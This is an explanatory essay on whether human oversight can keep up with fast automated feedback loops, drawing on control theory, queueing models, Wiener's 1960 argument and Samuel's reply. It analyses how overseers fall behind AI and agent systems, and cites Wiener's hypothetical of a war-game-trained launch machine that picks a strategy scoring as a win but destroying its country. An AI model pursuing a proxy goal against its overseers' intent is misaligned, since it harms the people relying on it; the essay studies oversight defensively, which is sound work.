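# Whether human oversight can keep pace with automated feedback loops

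## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Human oversight means having people watch an automated system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and manufacturing have relied on it for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk uses of artificial intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk and judges it by whether harm becomes rarer and milder, so a supervisor's presence alone is not enough. Many automated systems now sense, decide and act faster than a person can notice what they did, a problem the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in a 1960 essay. Whether people can still supervise such systems depends on how quickly damage builds up and on where in the process the person stands.

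### An ordering system and its manager

A hypothetical online shop wants to hold 1,000 phone chargers in its warehouse. Software reads the stock count every second and sends the supplier an order whenever the count is below 1,000. The goods arrive three days later. A manager reads a summary of the orders at nine each morning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes similar systems already in use: major retailers run software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and Walmart has automated negotiators that bargain with its suppliers within set limits.

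The software and the warehouse form a feedback loop, a process that measures its own output and uses the result to adjust what it does next. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control-engineering textbook, divides the basic loop into sensing, computation and actuation. Here, the software counts the chargers, works out the shortfall and sends the order. The target of 1,000 chargers is the set-point, and the shortfall is the error. The gain is how strongly the software reacts to a given error. At a gain of one, it orders one charger for each missing charger, and at a gain of two, it orders two.

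When the loop works, it is an example of negative feedback, which corrects errors. A shortfall leads to an order, and the order removes the shortfall. Positive feedback amplifies a deviation. If the shop's website lists the best-selling charger first, more buyers see it and buy it, so it stays on top. A brand that led by ten sales on Monday may lead by thousands on Friday without being any better. The terms "positive" and "negative" don't indicate whether the effect is good. *Feedback*, an EBSCO reference entry, distinguishes the two by whether they add to a system's input (positive) or subtract from it (negative).

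Negative feedback can also miss or overshoot its target, because its corrections arrive late. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2015), a chapter from Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, explains that information from a feedback loop can change only future behaviour. A shopkeeper who orders exactly the number of missing goods, ignoring what customers will buy before the delivery, never quite reaches the target. simularch's *System Dynamics* gives the related example of a car dealer whose deliveries take time. She sees a shortage and orders aggressively. Her earlier orders then arrive together with the new ones, leaving her with too many cars, so she cuts back and a shortage follows. If she corrects the whole gap at once, which amounts to a higher gain, the swings get worse because she is making larger changes based on outdated figures.

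Now suppose a programming mistake makes the shop's software count the chargers on the shelf but not those already on order. At three on a Monday afternoon, a school buys 300 chargers, and the software orders 300 more. One second later the shelf is still 300 short, so the software orders another 300. After a minute it has ordered 18,000. By nine the next morning, when the manager opens the summary, it has sent 64,800 orders for more than 19 million chargers.

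### The overseer's chain

The manager is the overseer, the person responsible for correcting or stopping the system when it goes wrong. To do so, she has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) and treat it as a control loop. Oversight is then a second, slower feedback loop around the automated one.

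The delay of that outer loop is the time from an event in the system until the overseer's correction takes effect. Suppose the manager needs twenty minutes to find the cause, ten to decide and five to switch the software off, and the supplier needs another hour to cancel the orders. Including the eighteen hours before she noticed anything, the delay is over nineteen and a half hours. Training her to diagnose faults faster would save a few minutes. An alarm that rang within a minute would cut the delay to 96 minutes, but the software would still run for 36 minutes before she switched it off, leaving some 648,000 chargers on order.

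A rule requiring the manager's signature before any order could take the day's total above 2,000 chargers would have saved the shop. Six orders come to 1,800, so the rule would have blocked the seventh within seconds of the sale. This is an automatic brake, a rule fixed in advance that halts or limits a system without waiting for a person.

Oversight can fail at any step. For noticing and understanding, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant signs reach the overseer in time and whether she can pick them out and read them correctly. For acting, they ask whether she has the authority and skill to intervene and whether a workable intervention exists then. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) add two conditions from earlier work on effective oversight. The overseer has to be in command of herself, so neither exhausted nor drunk, and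 she has to want to do the job properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has evidence she can use, enough time to weigh it, and both the power and a practical way to change what happens.

Oversight keeps pace when the chain finishes before the harm grows beyond what people can accept or undo. A slow overseer may be good enough for a slow system. Positive feedback also drives population growth, and *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* reports 21 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people worldwide in 2007. At those rates a population doubles in about 58 years, so a census every ten years gives ample warning. But if a loop doubles its output every minute, the output doubles 60 times between a manager's hourly checks.

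### Three ways of falling behind

An overseer can fall behind because of delay, limited throughput, or lack of understanding. Throughput is the number of decisions she can properly check in a given time. If she lacks understanding, she can see all of the system's actions in time and still be unable to tell whether they were right.

Decisions can be too fast, too hard to judge or too numerous for human oversight, and each problem can occur without the others. The charger software was simple, and anyone who read its rule would have spotted the mistake, but it acted too fast for anyone to step in. A bank might ask a statistical model for one recommendation a week on a large loan. The loan officer has five days to review it, but may still have no way to judge it because the model combines two thousand variables. Travel expense claims at a very large company are easy to read and not urgent, but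 10,000 may arrive in a day.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ten more managers would not have helped the shop, since all of them would have read the same summary at nine. Ten more clerks would help with the travel claims, as would more time, but more time might do nothing for the loan officer. Reid and colleagues divide the problems slightly differently, using "oversight saturation" for activity that is too fast and too plentiful for its reviewers, and "oversight illegibility" for activity that reviewers cannot reconstruct. Their example of illegibility is a group of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools) that hand work to one another. A reviewer may be able to read every agent's log and still not find the whole chain of reasoning behind a decision in any one of them. Grouping speed and volume together is reasonable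 for an office worried about tired reviewers, but it hides the fact that the shop needs a way to slow its system, while the company with the travel claims needs more clerks.

### Where the person stands

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A person is a gate if a computer carries out a plan only after they approve it, and a switch if it proceeds unless they object within thirty seconds. The two systems' screens might look almost identical, but if the person falls asleep, the first system stops and the second carries on.

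A gate therefore deals with delay crudely, by making the machine wait. This reduces throughput, because every action needs a person's attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. A switch lets the work continue, but it is useless if the damage is done before anyone can use it. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, because they consider someone whose click the process needs to be part of that process. They concede that legal writing often counts any human presence in the decision as oversight. The broader usage is more convenient, provided nobody treats a click as proof that the person checked anything.

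Oversight also differs in its timing. Oversight during the event means that a person watches and can step in before a decision takes effect. Baum and Laux define it by that ability to step in, not by how much time passes, so it includes a batch of decisions held overnight until someone releases it. Oversight before the event means that a person sets limits on what the system may do. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. No driver can correct the braking while it happens, but a person can adjust the trigger's sensitivity beforehand and readjust it after seeing how the car behaves. The cap on charger orders works the same way. Setting limits in advance avoids delay at the moment of action, but it requires a lot of understanding, since whoever sets the limits has to foresee what could go wrong.

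Audit means reviewing a system's actions after they happen. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant in this way for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of the assistant's chats with 159 statistics students and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Audit can correct only future behaviour, and only if the corrections reach the system. Here, the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and the team used it to update the assistant once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that audit also requires a log of the system's actions, and that a log of its predictions is not enough.

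### How many cases one person can check

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case and reviews for six hours a day can check 120 cases a day. An office that produces 10,000 decisions a day would need 84 such reviewers to check them all. If it employed only one, she could check 1.2% of the decisions. If she had to sign all of them, she would have about two seconds for each. For comparison, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave participants in their design workshops twenty minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or just under fifteen seconds per answer.

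Checking 1.2% of cases may be very useful, depending on the error. If the system gets 100 of the day's 10,000 cases wrong, a random sample of 120 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one of them. If it gets ten wrong, the chance falls to about 11%. Even if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample, nearly 99% of that day's wrong decisions still go out, on average. Sampling suits errors that recur and that the office can still reverse a week later.

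Offices can also choose what the reviewer sees. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact. If this filter passes one case in a hundred, the reviewer gets 100 cases a day and has time for all of them. But the filter now does part of the oversight, so she never sees a dangerous case that it marks as routine.

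A shortage of throughput soon turns into delay. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model review as a queue in which work arrives at random and competes for a fixed supply of human attention. The average wait before anyone looks at a case is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity that the incoming work takes up, s is the average time per case, and c measures how much that time varies (its standard deviation divided by its average). Take the single reviewer with her three-minute cases and let c equal one. With 60 cases a day she is half occupied, and a case waits three minutes on average. With 108 a day it waits 27 minutes. With 119 it waits 357 minutes, practically a full working day, although she is still, on paper, able to do all the work. At 120 and above there is no stable average and the queue grows without limit. If 150 cases arrive daily,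 the backlog grows by 30 a day. After twenty working days it stands at 600, and a new case waits a week for its turn.

The formula leaves out who controls the inflow, which matters in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) contrasts hospital diagnosis, where the institution controls the caseload and better tools for reviewers may be enough, with patent applications, court filings and journal submissions, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the system down, pause its less important parts or add people.

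### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments from principle, such as Wiener's, can identify a mechanism by which people lose control, but not how often it operates. Control theory is more exact. Given a loop's gain and lag, an engineer can prove whether it will settle or swing ever more widely, but the proof applies to a real organisation only as far as the organisation resembles the equations. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* notes that such models are used to explore what would happen under certain conditions, and that the reader has to judge whether those conditions will hold. Economists' long dispute over central planning concerns a different question, whether one overseer could ever gather the knowledge needed for good decisions. Past attempts to run economies by computer offer some practical evidence on this, but there have been few of them, and the effects of their politics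 are hard to separate from those of their engineering.

Experiments on human monitors can isolate causes because the researcher decides when the machine fails and knows the right answer, but they tend to be short, and the participants usually have little at stake. Field studies are more realistic, but it is harder to draw firm conclusions from them. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues criticise the reliance on brief laboratory work, but their own three-month study of real tutors had eight participants, too few for statistical tests. Accident inquiries can reconstruct a failure second by second and show which step of oversight failed. They cannot supply a failure rate, because investigators rarely report on cases where the overseer caught the problem.

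Administrative records can show how many decisions a system made and how many a person overturned, but a low overturn rate fits a reliable system and an inattentive reviewer equally well. Reid and colleagues suggest a test that would distinguish the two, in which an organisation inserts known errors into the stream of cases, at the ordinary workload, and counts how many its reviewers catch. Observations of AI agents at work are the newest evidence and become outdated the fastest. Public databases of AI incidents are of limited help because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they mostly capture dramatic failures that became public and miss the subtler ones that companies discover internally.

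## Wiener's argument from time scales and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living beings and machines. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he argued that people might fail to stop a machine in time even if they controlled its switch. The journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was attacking a popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so its makers can always step in and change its policy. Four months later, Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote a checkers program of the kind Wiener had discussed, defended much of that belief in the same journal.

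### The argument in steps

Wiener's essay wanders through game theory, slavery and fairy tales, but the argument about speed comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people, and more precisely.
2. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but this may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task.
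3. Human action is itself a feedback process. To correct a machine, people need information about it while there is still time to change its course.
4. Therefore people may be able to switch a machine off and still not know, until too late, that they should.

The first premise doesn't require a machine more intelligent than its makers. In the second, Wiener concedes to his opponents that people could eventually understand any machine, and denies only that they will do so soon enough.

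Wiener expected a long wait because machines had begun to learn. A simple checkers program scores each legal move with a fixed formula that adds up such things as pieces won, mobility and command of the board, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also keeps a record of past games and adjusts the weights in the formula to favour positions that led to wins. In an example from Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. No person chooses the new weights, so anyone who wants to know why the program made a move has to reconstruct how it arrived at them. According to the 1960 essay, such machines could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

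Wiener concludes only that people *may* be too late. He holds that to avoid disaster, their understanding of the machine should develop in step with its performance, and his premises don't rule that out for a slow or simple machine.

### What the four examples add

Wiener's car is the clearest example of the problem of delay. A driver heading for a wall understands the danger, wants to stop and has working brakes. But at 100 kilometres an hour the car covers about 28 metres each second, so a driver who needs a second to react would hit a wall 20 metres away before braking.

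The example of ataxia, a loss of bodily coordination, supports the third premise and doesn't involve speed. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his body's position. Operators in a control room with an emergency stop but no working gauges have much the same problem.

In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. He sees the water rising and knows exactly what he wants, but he doesn't know the counter-spell. Wiener remarks that if the boy had had to look it up in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. He should have learned the counter-spell before enchanting the broom.

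Wiener's bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, about 1.8 million will be in the warehouse after six months. Nothing here happens at electronic speed, and the owner could have closed the factory on any morning. Even a slow process can do damage before its overseer knows to intervene, if his information is slow enough. But this example is the weakest of the four as evidence that machines are too fast for people, since an ordinary stock report would have saved him.

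### Different clocks

Wiener argued that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is slower. This is broader than the claim readers usually attribute to him, that machines are too fast. In his own example, the faster one is a person, a scientist who hopes that her work serves human ends. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in an individual's life, so she can only partly check whether her work does so and has to guess at the rest by imagining where it may lead.

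The car dealer who over-ordered had a similar problem, since she could order cars faster than they could arrive. An inspector who visits a factory every day may see nothing wrong for ten years if its waste takes that long to make anyone ill. Making overseers faster therefore won't always solve the problem. Wiener asserts this without proving it, leaving control theorists to work out when a late correction makes matters worse.

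### When nobody can interfere in time

Wiener's other neglected claim is that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on artificial intelligence in education, calls this caution largely disregarded, but omits the word "efficiently" when quoting it. With that word, the warning also covers machines that have an off switch nobody can use well enough, a much larger class than machines with no off switch.

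Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets the money as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. His real-world equivalent was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that scored as a win but destroyed the country.

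If a machine has the right purpose, its speed matters less. For example, a bottle factory that matched its output to its sales could run safely for months without a visit from its owner. Wiener was in effect recommending that people oversee machines in advance, which depends on foresight.

Wiener had long doubted that people were good at this. In 1949, *The New York Times* commissioned an essay from him on what the machine age would be like. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, asked for a rewrite, but the paper printed neither version, according to its own later account, which Beyond THC reposted. *The Machine Age* (1949) stayed in MIT's archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in 2012. In an extract that Vice printed, Wiener says that people who gain the power to carry out their will are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently, and that each degree of independence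 given to a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. In another line, which appears in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he says that machines will do what people ask of them, which may not be what people ought to ask.

*God and Golem, Inc.*, published after Wiener's death, returns to the sorcerer's apprentice. The book also argues, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), that human weakness had so far limited the damage from human folly, and that automation would greatly increase the damage from errors of foresight. So each minute of an overseer's delay would also do more damage.

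### Samuel's answer

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply that Samuel published on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put into it comes out. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

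Samuel could be right about all of this and the argument about speed would still stand. The charger software had no will, and it ordered its 19 million chargers by following its programmer's instructions. Wiener's three premises hold for such a machine too. If anything, Samuel's account makes the warning about purposes more pressing, because a machine that carries out only its programmer's instructions will also carry out the mistaken ones.

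To "put in" a result can also mean either to supply everything that determines it or to know what it will be. A student can write a short program that prints the ten-thousandth digit of pi without knowing the digit. Similarly, Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, gave his program a list of factors that might matter in the game, but not their correct weights, which he described as "unknown and unspecified". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener agrees that the designer built in the program's skill, in one sense, but points out that a designer who had foreseen all its habits should have had no trouble beating it. Yet Samuel lost to it rather consistently for a considerable time. An overseer needs to know what a system will do, or find out quickly, and writing the system doesn't guarantee that the overseer can do either.

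### What Samuel gets right

Wiener had partly invited the reply by suggesting that machines could have a will that rivals ours. His essay compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and it cites the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind. The argument about time scales is better without these passages, because it then depends only on reaction times and missing information.

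Samuel's view also rightly places responsibility with people, since a person told the bottle factory to maximise production. If a machine has no will to resist its overseer, much of the problem becomes ordinary engineering, such as better gauges, a stop command prepared in advance, or a cap on what the machine may do before someone checks it.

The checkers story partly supports him. Wiener reports that Samuel, who was not an expert player, could beat his program again after a little more instruction and practice. His understanding did catch up, and he lost some games of checkers while it did. The same delay would be much more serious if the machine were trading shares or launching missiles.

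Samuel's view did not soften over the next two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he wrote comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), for the mathematician P. R. Masani on a paper of Wiener's from the early 1950s. He praised the paper as level-headed, but said that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had turned out largely unjustified. This is weak evidence against Wiener's 1960 argument. Samuel also noted there that the automatic factory was still not fully realised, so two uneventful decades had barely tested what happens when such factories run by themselves.

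The version that Samuel (1981) sent the next day comes with several drafts, parts of which bring the two men closer to agreement. In one, Samuel says the computer is a million times faster than the brain, a stronger form of Wiener's first premise. In another, he accuses Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet he endorses Wiener's earlier view that machines are dangerous only as embodiments of human stupidity, and the bottle factory is a fair example of that. Apart from the talk of a machine's will, the two men disagree mainly about how large the danger is.

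### Michael and public decisions

The overseers Wiener discusses are mostly programmers and owners. The social scientist Donald Michael (1962) extended the worry to government and the public in *Cybernation*, a report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions whose title was his term for automation and computers together. He quoted Wiener's passage on human action as feedback and warned that democracy would need far more understanding of these machines to survive.

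Some of his material counts against Wiener. The shops of the Grayson-Robinson clothing chain sent in their sales tags every day, and by Wednesday of the following week a computer had produced reports showing, among other things, which stock was not selling. With such a system, a bottle manufacturer making 10,000 surplus bottles a day would have learned of the glut within about ten days and been left with 100,000 of them instead of 1.8 million. Computers can therefore speed up the overseer as well as the process, at least where the delay comes from collecting figures. They would be less help to the driver in front of the wall, unless they also controlled the brakes.

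Michael also saw why organisations would not wait until they understood their machines. He cites an official of a large electrical company who said the question was no longer whether to automate but how far and how fast, because competitors would automate anyway. Michael thought the same pressure probably applied to competing nations. The United States government was already using 524 computers, and he expected such machines to inform economic policy and military strategy. Wiener had ended his essay by rejecting the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. If the official was right, a company that followed this advice while its competitors did not might lose its customers.

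In a later passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), Michael predicts that people with a talent for working with the machines would need training from childhood, as intensive as a ballerina's. If so, very few people could judge whether a decision based on a computer's analysis was sound. Michael headed one part of his discussion of public opinion "The Inevitability of Ignorance". Voters face the loan officer's difficulty rather than the driver's, since they may have four years to think about an economic plan and still be unable to assess the model behind it. Michael's evidence on training is mixed, since he also reports that non-specialists could learn to operate the smaller computers in a few hours, using pre-recorded instruction tapes. But an official who can run a tape that someone else wrote may not be able to tell whether its answer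 is right.

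## What control theory says about a slow or overloaded supervisor

Control theory is the mathematical study of feedback loops. For simple systems, it makes precise Wiener's claim about controllers on different time scales. An engineer who knows how fast a deviation grows can calculate the longest delay at which an overseer can still control it, and the least information the overseer needs. The theory also explains how people have long run machines that are faster than they are. They set targets for a faster controller and let it make the individual corrections.

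### How late a correction can come

Suppose the shop from the earlier example is short of x chargers. It orders new ones at a rate of k times the shortfall per day, and they arrive τ days later. Leaving sales aside, the shortfall then changes at the rate

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

The gain k is now a rate, so at 0.5 per day the shop orders half of the missing chargers per day. Each delivery is based on the shortfall τ days earlier, regardless of what has happened since.

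At the edge of stability, the shortfall swings with constant amplitude, like x = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). The correction is −k cos(ωt − ωτ), which equals −k sin(ωt) if the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ωτ = π/2). The rate of change equals the correction when k = ω, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if kτ is smaller and grow if it is larger. If kτ is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the stock returns to its target without overshooting.

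With a three-day delivery time, the gain therefore has to stay below 0.52 per day. The shop's faulty software reordered the whole shortfall every second, which is a gain of 86,400 per day, about 165,000 times the limit. But a manager with the same delivery time could restock safely by ordering a tenth of the shortfall each day. Delay alone doesn't prevent an overseer from correcting a deviation that stays constant while she waits.

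### Deviations that grow by themselves

Many dangerous deviations don't stay where they are. If a deviation grows at rate a, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The gain must now exceed a, or the growth exceeds the correction. It must also be low enough to avoid growing swings. A longer delay lowers this upper limit until no gain meets both conditions.

A short calculation shows where that happens. If x changes slowly, its old value x(t − τ) is roughly x − τx′. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

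(1 − kτ) · x′ = (a − k) · x

Because k is larger than a, the right-hand side is negative when x is positive. So x shrinks only if kτ is below 1, which requires aτ to be below 1 as well. The approximation fails for fast swings, but the exact calculation gives the same limit on the delay. A doubling takes 0.69/a, so the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

The exact upper limit on the gain is √(a² + ω²), where ω is the smallest positive solution of tan(ωτ) = ω/a. For a deviation that doubles every second, a is 0.69 per second and the limits are as follows.

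| Delay | Gains that work (per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.69 to 15.3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.69 to 2.72 |
| 1 second | 0.69 to 1.16 |
| 1.25 seconds | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| 2 seconds | none |

At a delay of one second, the overseer has to choose her gain with some care. At two seconds, weak corrections let the deviation keep growing, and strong ones produce ever wider swings. The longest delay at which she can keep control is proportional to the doubling time. For anything that doubles every hour, that limit is 87 minutes, so the shop manager's 96 minutes would be too long even with an alarm.

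These limits apply to someone who steers a process that has to keep running. An overseer who can shut the process down for good needs only one correction, but the longer she delays, the more the deviation grows before that correction takes effect. Two doublings multiply the deviation by four, which may be tolerable, but twenty multiply it by about a million.

### Predicting past the delay

An overseer whose information is late can still calculate the current deviation. She takes the last reading, adds the growth since then, and subtracts the effect of the corrections she has already made. If her model is exact, she can act as though there were no delay, and any gain above *a* works. The shop's software would do this if it counted the chargers on order as well as those on the shelf. It would also depend on its model being right. If the supplier lost an order for 300 chargers without reporting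 it, the software would go on counting them and the shelf would stay 300 short.

Model errors do far more harm when deviations grow on their own. Suppose a deviation doubles every second, the readings are ten seconds old, and the overseer is holding the deviation steady at one unit. Left alone, one unit would have become 1,024 in ten seconds, so her corrections have removed 1,023. She estimates the current deviation by subtracting the second number from the first. If she underestimates the growth rate by a tenth of one percent, she calculates both numbers as about 1,017, and the difference falls slightly below zero. She concludes that she has overcorrected and pushes in the wrong direction. With a delay of two seconds, she would be subtracting three from four, and the same error would hardly matter.

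Even an exact model of the system can't predict new disturbances. If one starts just after a reading, it will grow about a thousandfold before a correction ten seconds later.

### How much information she needs

An overseer can also fail because too little information reaches her, even if it arrives without delay. Suppose she knows only that a deviation lies within a range one metre wide. If the deviation doubles every second, so does the range. One yes-or-no answer each second, telling her whether the deviation is in the upper half of the range, cuts the range back to one metre. With fewer answers, the range grows without limit, however well she chooses her corrections.

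A supervisor needs at least one bit of information, or one yes-or-no answer, each time a deviation doubles. By the data-rate theorem, a deviation that grows by a factor λ at each step requires at least log₂ λ bits per step, and the requirements of independent deviations add up. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain that a controller with n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different responses. The log₂ λ formula holds for linear systems, in which a deviation twice as large grows twice as fast. It also applies to nonlinear systems close to a steady state, but the requirement can differ far from one.

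A controller can keep a system stable with very little information, if it is the right information. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter describe a system whose deviation grows by half at each step and is then moved by a random shock of up to 0.5 either way. The observer reports only whether the deviation is positive, and the controller pushes it by 1.5 in the opposite direction. A deviation between 0 and 2 grows to between 0 and 3, the push brings it to between −1.5 and 1.5, and the shock leaves it between −2 and 2. The same holds on the negative side, so the deviation never leaves that range. The controller uses one bit per step, and the theoretical minimum is 0.58.

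The bits also have to arrive on time. Claude Shannon's capacity, the usual measure of a communication channel, is defined for a receiver that can wait as long as necessary for a reliable message. Sahai and Mitter show that enough capacity in this sense does not guarantee control, because the deviation grows during the wait. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step and every report contains a thousand bits, but one report in three never arrives. A run of n missing reports has probability (1/3)ⁿ and multiplies the square of the deviation by 4ⁿ. The product, (4/3)ⁿ, grows without limit, so the average squared deviation does too, however detailed the reports are. It stays bounded only if fewer than one report in four goes missing. A supervisor who reads thoroughly but looks away at random moments has the same weakness.

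Uncertainty about the system raises the required data rate further. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculate the minimum for a controller that has only an approximate value for a growth factor. If the factor may lie anywhere between 1.65 and 2.35 per step, their formula gives a minimum of 1.28 bits per step. A controller with the exact value would need only 1.23 bits per step even at 2.35, the worst case in the range.

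### A hundred deviations and ten bits per second

A plant with 100 independent deviations, each doubling every second, needs at least 100 bits of information per second to stay under control. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second. They count how many distinct actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. The rate is similar when a person looks without acting. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspects the cube for 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second.

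At ten bits per second, one person could at best hold ten of the plant's 100 deviations. She could hold all 100 if they doubled every ten seconds, and 36,000 if they doubled every hour. Dividing one estimate by the other treats a person as a communication channel, an idea with some experimental support. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, the psychologist W. E. Hick found in 1952 that each doubling of the number of options added about the same amount of time to a person's choice, as it would if people processed information at a constant rate.

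The figure of ten is rough. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for choosing between options to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits per second. Estimates also depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) puts speech at about 39 bits per second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. Even the highest of these rates, 50 bits per second, would cover only half of the 100 deviations.

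*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a more serious objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue in a reply that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. A person who trips and recovers her balance corrects many fast deviations without thinking. This matters because the data-rate theorem is about control, and balance is a control problem. But a supervisor who reads alerts and decides what to do is thinking deliberately, and Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument for the limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

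The estimate may even overstate what the supervisor can do. It comes largely from practised people doing tasks where they knew which information mattered. The theorem also assumes that every bit bears on the deviation, whereas a control-room screen shows a great deal of information that doesn't.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that the ten bits count a person's choices but not the work of executing them. Someone turning a Rubik's cube chooses a few moves per second, and the hands, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism carry them out. A supervisor's few bits may likewise be enough if something faster acts on them.

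### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, approached overload by counting responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" for the number of distinguishable states or responses a system has. For example, a water tank might receive a surplus of one to four litres a minute, while its operator can drain either one litre or three. The table shows the resulting excess or shortfall in litres each minute.

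| Surplus | Drain 1 | Drain 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | +3 | +1 |

No number occurs twice in a column, so a single response can bring only one of the four surpluses to a given result, and two responses can bring at most two. Four surpluses must then lead to at least 4/2 = 2 different results. The operator reaches this minimum by draining one litre when the surplus is 1 or 2 and three litres when it is 3 or 4, which leaves either 0 or +1. She would need four settings to get 0 every time.

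Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances leaves at least D/R different results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this in logarithms, so the remaining variety is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the regulator. The operator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. If its owners add two more types, the robot must distinguish six situations and act correctly in each.

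People often shorten the law to "a controller must be as complex as what it controls", which leaves out the condition that no result occurs twice in a column. If the operator can close the inlet, that one response brings all four surpluses to zero. An emergency stop works the same way. An overseer who has one doesn't need a separate remedy for every fault, but using it loses whatever the system was producing. The law therefore limits overseers who are willing to stop a varied process much less than those who want to keep it running well.

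### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Taken at face value, the title implies that an overseer who doesn't understand a system can't regulate it well.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the results as predictable as possible. Their proof shows only that the simplest of these regulators always give the same response to the same state of the system. In the tank example, the rule "drain one litre for a surplus of 1 or 2 and three litres for 3 or 4" is such a regulator, and in the theorem's sense it is a model of the tank.

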